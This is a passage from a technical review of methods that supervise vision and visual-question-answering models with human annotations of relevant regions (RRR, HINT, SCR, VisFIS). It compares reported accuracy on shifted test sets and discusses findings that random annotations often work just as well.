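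| IBP-Ex and RRR | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

RRR raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. The improvement was clearest on the artificial shortcuts and least certain on the leaves, where the standard deviation was 20.6 points. On the real skin lesions and leaves, RRR's scores were close to those Heo and colleagues found for a similar penalty. Smoothing the gradient made the map less noisy but did little to improve the model.

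However, RRR lowered average accuracy across the groups in the skin lesion dataset from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues measured how much each network's gradients could vary in the irrelevant and relevant regions. RRR's gradients hardly varied in either region, and Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the network had learned poorly from both. Its ratio of irrelevant to relevant variation was still the lowest on this dataset, so a low ratio alone does not show that RRR succeeded.

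Dembinsky and colleagues tested an objective called Invariance, which is similar to RRR's loss but not identical. It penalises saliency outside the object. Another of their objectives, Alignment, trains the saliency map to match the object's mask. They compared these two with two methods that change the images. Sufficiency trains the model on images that show only the object, and Uncertainty discourages confident predictions when the object is missing.

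The images show items of clothing on unrelated photographs. The shortcut is a coloured square, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Each method's penalty weight was the one that gave the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, which probably makes all the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

Invariance and Alignment raised the share of saliency on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and changed the saliency maps less. Uncertainty rarely helped, much like the equal-probability loss that Chang and colleagues tried on counterfactual images.

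The improvement in the maps also depended on how Dembinsky and colleagues computed them. They trained with input gradients, and the gains carried over well to other gradient-based maps, such as integrated gradients. The gains were weaker and less consistent for maps made by hiding parts of the image or fitting a simpler model, including LIME. Scoring a model with the same kind of map used in training can therefore exaggerate the improvement.

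As in Lee and colleagues' comparisons, gradient penalties can improve accuracy on shifted data, and other ways of using human knowledge often improve it more. The size of the benefit differs between studies. RRR gained 63 points on Ghitu and colleagues' Decoy MNIST, while Dembinsky and colleagues' average gain was below 2 points. That average is lower partly because it includes weak shortcuts, where there was little to correct, and the tint, which a mask cannot separate from the object. Lee and colleagues and Ghitu and colleagues also compared RRR with their own methods, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues tested only existing objectives.

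## Tests on visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a written question about a photograph. The easiest shortcut is in the question, whereas in the image tests it was usually in the picture. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that about 40% of questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis". So a model can learn to say "tennis" whatever the photograph shows. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a language prior.

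VQA-CP is the usual test of whether a model relies on the wording of the question instead of the image. It redistributes the questions of a standard dataset, VQA v2, so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, and the wording no longer predicts the answer. UpDn, the model that most of this research uses, scores about 63% on VQA v2 but only about 40% on VQA-CP.

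UpDn takes its visual input from an object detector, which finds boxes in the photograph, typically 36, and describes each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. UpDn weights these vectors according to the question, combines them and chooses an answer from a fixed list. Human marks in these experiments therefore apply to whole boxes rather than individual pixels.

A mask over the boxes cannot stop the model from using the language prior, because the model still needs the question. A penalty like RRR's doesn't help much either, because a model that ignores the photograph incurs no penalty. Methods for VQA therefore also try to increase the influence of the relevant boxes on the answer.

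### Ranking the boxes as people do

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used marks from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. These marks covered about 6% of the dataset. Each box in a photograph gets a human score $h$ between 0 and 1, which is higher when the sharpening was more concentrated inside the box. The model's score $g$ for a box is the sum of the gradients of the true answer's score with respect to the box's features.

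HINT compares the two rankings. If $S$ is the set of pairs of boxes that the model ranks in the opposite order to people, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{(r,r')\in S} |g_{r'} - g_r| + \lambda L_{\text{answers}}.$$

Suppose the question is "What is the man eating?" and people score the banana 0.9, the man 0.6 and the table 0.2. If the model's gradients for them are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the model wrongly ranks the man and the table above the banana. The man and banana pair adds 0.4 to the loss, and the table and banana pair adds 0.1.

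The formula has two weaknesses. The ranking term is zero for a model that ignores the photograph too, because that model's gradients are equal on all boxes. Opposite effects within a box also cancel. If increasing one feature of the banana's box raises the answer's score by 3 and increasing another lowers it by 3, the box's importance comes out as zero even though the model uses both features.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, and on VQA v2 from 62.9% to 63.4%. For a model trained on VQA v2, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ones rose from about zero to 0.18. Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's internal weights on the boxes left accuracy on VQA-CP almost unchanged, at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that later layers may not use a box, even if its weight is high. When they hid boxes one at a time, the effect on the prediction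 had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the weights.

Training a captioning model with HINT raised the correlation with human marks from 0.008 to 0.17 but hardly changed the quality of the captions, which rose slightly on a shifted test set and fell slightly on the ordinary one. People who compared the saliency maps still judged the HINT model more reasonable in 50% of cases and the original in 33%.

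Wu and Mooney thought that the marks could not support an exact ranking. Their method, SCR, takes a set of six boxes that probably includes a relevant one, and requires only that the most influential box in the set matter at least as much to the model as every box outside it. In the banana example, if the set contains the man and the banana, the loss is zero because the man's gradient of 0.5 already exceeds the table's 0.2.

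SCR adds a second loss for wrong answers. Wu and Mooney found that a model could answer "hot dog" because of the banana in an image, even though the right answer was "banana", since "hot dog" is a much more common answer in the training data. For each wrong answer that the model prefers to the right one, the loss lowers that answer's sensitivity to the box that most supports the right answer. Before this training, in 35.5% of test questions, the model's wrong answer was more sensitive to that box than the right answer was. Training reduced this to 19.6%.

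The relaxed ranking loss alone raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 47.8%, and the two losses together raised it to 49.5%. For that result, Wu and Mooney marked detected objects by matching them to nouns in written human explanations. When they took the nouns from the questions and answers instead, the objects marked this way included little more than half of those marked from explanations. Accuracy was still 48.5%, so about nine tenths of the gain did not depend on the human explanations.

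### The same gains from random marks

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the marks mattered. They trained UpDn in the ordinary way, then continued training with HINT or SCR and one of four kinds of marks: human scores, reversed scores ($1-h$), random scores that stayed fixed, or random scores that changed on every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

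| Marks | HINT, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

Marking the wrong boxes worked as well as marking the right ones, with no statistically significant differences between the kinds of marks. A model trained with human marks and one trained with random or reversed marks were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

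The gain came almost entirely from yes-or-no questions. HINT with human marks raised UpDn's accuracy on these from 41.1% to 65.2%. On the large group of questions whose answers are neither yes or no nor a number, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 47.5%. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common in testing. UpDn's 41.1% is worse than random guessing, so anything that weakens its preference for "no" should help. SCR with random marks had the highest accuracy on yes-or-no questions, at 74.7%.

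Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work as regularisers, which make the model fit the training data less closely. To test this, they replaced the marks with a loss that trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, including the correct one. This loss uses no information about the image, and when they applied it to 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CP.

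Their results on VQA v2, where the language prior still helps on the test data, support the same conclusion. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with HINT and by the same amount with SCR. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small improvement on this dataset, but only when training continued on all the questions instead of just those with human-marked regions.

Human marks changed the saliency scores a little. The scores' rank correlation with the human scores was 0.10 for HINT with human marks, 0.05 for HINT with fixed random marks and 0.01 for plain UpDn. The better alignment did not improve accuracy. Even with human marks, the most influential box was not among the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

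Shrestha and colleagues' argument from training accuracy is weaker than their others. They say that a model that really used the image would not lose so much training accuracy, but a model can also lose training accuracy by giving up a useful shortcut. Their test with random marks is much better evidence, because it changes only which regions are marked.

### VisFIS and its random-mark control

Ying, Hase and Bansal, in *VisFIS* (2022), set out to find a method that passes this test. VisFIS, short for Visual Feature Importance Supervision, combines a saliency penalty like RRR's with edited inputs like CIDG's. Let $h$ be the human scores, $m$ the relevance mask obtained by applying a threshold to them, and $g$ the saliency map. Let $x_m$ be the input with every box outside the marked region hidden, and $x_{1-m}$ the input with the marked boxes hidden. To hide a box, the method replaces its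 features with a vector of −1s. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(y,\hat y(x)\bigr) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(y,\hat y(x_m)\bigr) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U,\hat y(x_{1-m})\bigr) - \lambda_3\cos(h,g) + \lambda_4\bigl\lVert(1-m)\odot g\bigr\rVert_1.$$

After the ordinary cross-entropy come four terms:

- *Sufficiency* trains the model to give the right answer from the marked boxes alone, as with CIDG's factual images.
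- *Uncertainty* trains it to spread its probability evenly over all answers when the marked boxes are missing. $U$ is the even distribution and KL measures the distance from it.
- *Alignment* rewards a saliency map that points in the same direction as the human scores.
- *Invariance* penalises saliency outside the marks, after scaling the map to a length of 1.

Ying and colleagues tried several saliency maps, including ones based on hiding boxes. The full method was most accurate with the plain gradient of the target logit.

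The tests used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple objects with exact masks. GQA has real photographs with questions built from lists of the objects in them, so the boxes around the relevant objects are known. VQA-HAT has real photographs with the marks people made by sharpening blurred images. In each dataset, questions were grouped by their opening words, and the groups were distributed unevenly between the training data and a shifted test set. The VQA-HAT tests left out yes-or-no and number questions, which removes the easiest way for a regulariser to appear successful.

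The table gives UpDn's accuracy on the shifted test sets.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding random boxes, no marks | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| Relaxed ranking (from SCR) | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| GradMask | 37.5% | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| Gradient penalty and shuffled background | 35.4% | 30.4% | 18.0% |
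| Gradient penalty and noisy background | 38.3% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS was the most accurate on all three, but it did worse than ordinary training when the marks were random. With human marks, it also improved accuracy on ordinary test data, from 71.4% to 72.8% on CLEVR-XAI and from 51.8% to 54.8% on GQA. GradMask's gain of 0.7 points on CLEVR-XAI is smaller than the margin of error.

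Ying and colleagues attribute the "shuffled background" method to Chang and colleagues, but it is only a partial version of CIDG, with a gradient penalty and no counterfactual loss. Its poor results are probably due more to shuffling than to CIDG. Shuffling the pixels of a lake still leaves lake-coloured pixels, but each position in a box's vector has its own meaning, so shuffling the positions produces nonsense. When Ying and colleagues compared five ways of hiding boxes in a version of their own method, validation accuracy was 46% with shuffling and 69% to 71% with the other four.

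The 7-point gain on CLEVR-XAI may also be an overestimate. With three new splits between training and test questions, VisFIS gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points over ordinary training.

HINT and the relaxed ranking might have done better with other settings. Ying and colleagues chose the penalty weights by accuracy on validation data that shared the training data's language prior, which tends to favour weak penalties. The chosen weight for both methods was 0.001.

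### Which terms need the marks

Ying and colleagues also trained UpDn with each term alone. The table gives accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test set and map alignment, which is the rank correlation between the saliency map and the human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Terms added to ordinary training | Accuracy | Map alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 28.6 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 8.6 |
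| Alignment | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.6% | 35.7 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8% | 22.7 |

The invariance term raised accuracy by 2.1 points without improving the map's alignment. According to the appendix, the term in this row used a "keep-one-in" map, which scores each box by hiding all the others. It did not penalise a gradient. The GradMask row in the earlier table tests a gradient penalty alone.

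VisFIS was the most accurate, although its maps were less well aligned than those of an ordinary model. This may be partly because Ying and colleagues trained VisFIS with gradients but measured alignment with keep-one-in maps. However, this difference cannot explain the invariance row, where training and measurement both used keep-one-in maps and alignment still did not improve.

An experiment in the appendix of *VisFIS* shows more precisely which terms benefit from the human marks. It gives random marks to one term at a time and correct marks to the other three.

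| Term with random marks | Accuracy, shifted CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Sufficiency | 36.7% |
| Alignment | 39.6% |
| Uncertainty | 41.9% |
| Invariance | 44.2% |

The invariance term, the one closest to RRR, worked just as well when it penalised saliency on random boxes, so its contribution to VisFIS looks like the regularisation that Shrestha and colleagues described. The sufficiency term lost its whole gain when the marks were random, partly because random marks do harm. For each question, they hide the same boxes from the model throughout training, often including the object the question asks about, yet the model must still give the right answer.

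That harm makes the random-mark control weaker evidence that correct marks help, since a method can fail with random marks without gaining anything from correct ones. A fairer baseline is to hide a new random set of boxes each time, which needs no marks. This reached 39.1%, compared with 40.9% for correct marks in the sufficiency term alone and 43.8% for VisFIS. The marks therefore helped, mainly through the edited inputs and the reward for alignment.

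### When alignment predicts a correct answer

Across the models trained on CLEVR-XAI, average map alignment had almost no relationship with accuracy (correlation 0.14, margin of error 0.19). Ying and colleagues then grouped about four million individual predictions by how faithful the map was. They measured faithfulness by how far the model's confidence fell when they kept or removed the boxes that the map ranked highest.

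When the map was faithful, the fitted probability of a correct answer was about 90% for the maps best aligned with the human marks and about 12.5% for the worst aligned. Alignment barely predicted whether the answer was correct when the map was unfaithful. In one example, a model wrongly calls some food a hot dog even though its map, one of the least faithful, closely matches the human marks.

This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. Ying and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the link between alignment and accuracy need not be causal. Some questions may be easy enough that the model both finds the right object and answers correctly.

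A developer might try to avoid saliency maps by testing the model's behaviour on edited inputs. Ying and colleagues propose three such "right for the right reasons" metrics: accuracy when the model is given only the marked boxes, confidence when it is given only the unmarked ones, and how often its answer stays the same when unmarked boxes are added to the marked ones. VisFIS improved all three on CLEVR-XAI, raising accuracy on the marked boxes alone from 48.8% to 76.7%.

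They then tested whether these metrics, measured on ordinary test data, could predict a model's accuracy on the shifted test set. They fitted the prediction on 90 models and tested it on 10 others, repeating this many times. Accuracy on ordinary test data alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted set. Adding the three metrics gave 0.852, so they did not improve the prediction. The results were similar for LXMERT, a larger model, and on VQA-HAT. On GQA, the metrics raised the correlation slightly, from 0.859 to 0.875.

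One reason may be that the metrics partly measure whether a model is used to hidden boxes. A model trained without marks, but with random boxes hidden, scored 73.6% when shown only the marked boxes, almost as high as VisFIS. Another version of the invariance term directly trained the model to give the same answer when unmarked boxes changed. It had the best invariance score (93%), but its shifted accuracy was 35.9%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

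### Missing objects and weak tests

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, offer another explanation for the poor results of HINT and SCR. Both methods train the model to rely on marked boxes, but the object detector may have missed the relevant object or mislabeled it. If the detector labels a cow as a horse, for example, the method trains the model to rely on wrong information. In Reich and Schultz's GQA data, only 30% of the training questions had all the relevant information in the boxes. Choosing boxes by location alone marked an average of 5.4 per question, but only 2.6 had the right content.

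To correct this, they described each box by its object's name, attributes and position. They then added missing objects and fixed wrong descriptions in the training data, and marked only boxes with the right content. The test data kept the detector's errors. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on a shifted GQA test set.

| Training | Detector's objects | Corrected objects |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 43.2% | 45.4% |
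| HINT | 41.8% | 46.5% |
| SCR | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| VisFIS | 44.1% | 48.7% |

With the detector's objects, HINT and SCR did slightly worse than training without marks. With corrected objects, they gained just over one point and VisFIS gained 3.3. The differences were larger on questions with complete test input, so errors in the input seem to hide some of the benefit of marks. But correcting the objects helped even without marks, and going back to marks chosen by location lowered scores by at most 0.7 points, so precise marks account for only a small part of the improvement. The corrections did not help consistently on VQA-HAT, where object labels are much sparser.

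Models can also answer questions in the shifted tests correctly without properly using the relevant part of the image. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that a test of whether a model uses that part should be impossible to pass without using it. They classified each answer by whether the model relied on the relevant objects. On the shifted GQA test, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and relied on the relevant objects for only 14.9% of questions. About two thirds of its correct answers therefore came without proper use of those objects. Some of these will be lucky guesses, and the measure may misjudge some answers, but the share is too large to ignore.

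Changing how often each answer occurs makes one shortcut unreliable but leaves others in place. Reich and Schultz therefore built a test that changes the relevant object instead. If the question is "What animal is in the picture?" and the answer is "cat", they edit the description of the cat's box to say "dog" or "bird" and expect the model's answer to change to match. The UpDn model scored 16.3% on the edited inputs and 40.1% on the originals, and only 3.7% of its answers were correct without relying on the relevant objects.

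Training on corrected objects raised UpDn's score on this test to 64.4%, with no saliency term in the loss. Three other models improved to between 59% and 64%. Some of the gain may come from the edited test boxes having accurate descriptions, like the corrected training boxes. The gain is still far larger than any that HINT, SCR or VisFIS achieved in the other tests by adding terms to the loss.

### Boxes and older models

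In all these experiments, the marked regions are boxes that an object detector has already separated from the rest of the photograph. Ying and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to models that work on pixels. Boxes are easier to annotate, and hiding one does not require the infilling that CIDG needs.

The models, UpDn (2018) and LXMERT (2019), are also old. Both choose from a fixed list of answers, while current vision-language models write their answers freely and have learned from far more images and text. The LXMERT results give some reason to expect smaller gains from stronger models. LXMERT had already learned from a large collection of images and text before Ying and colleagues trained it on CLEVR-XAI. Its shifted accuracy was 73.8% without marks, twice UpDn's. VisFIS raised it to 74.8% and HINT to 74.6%.
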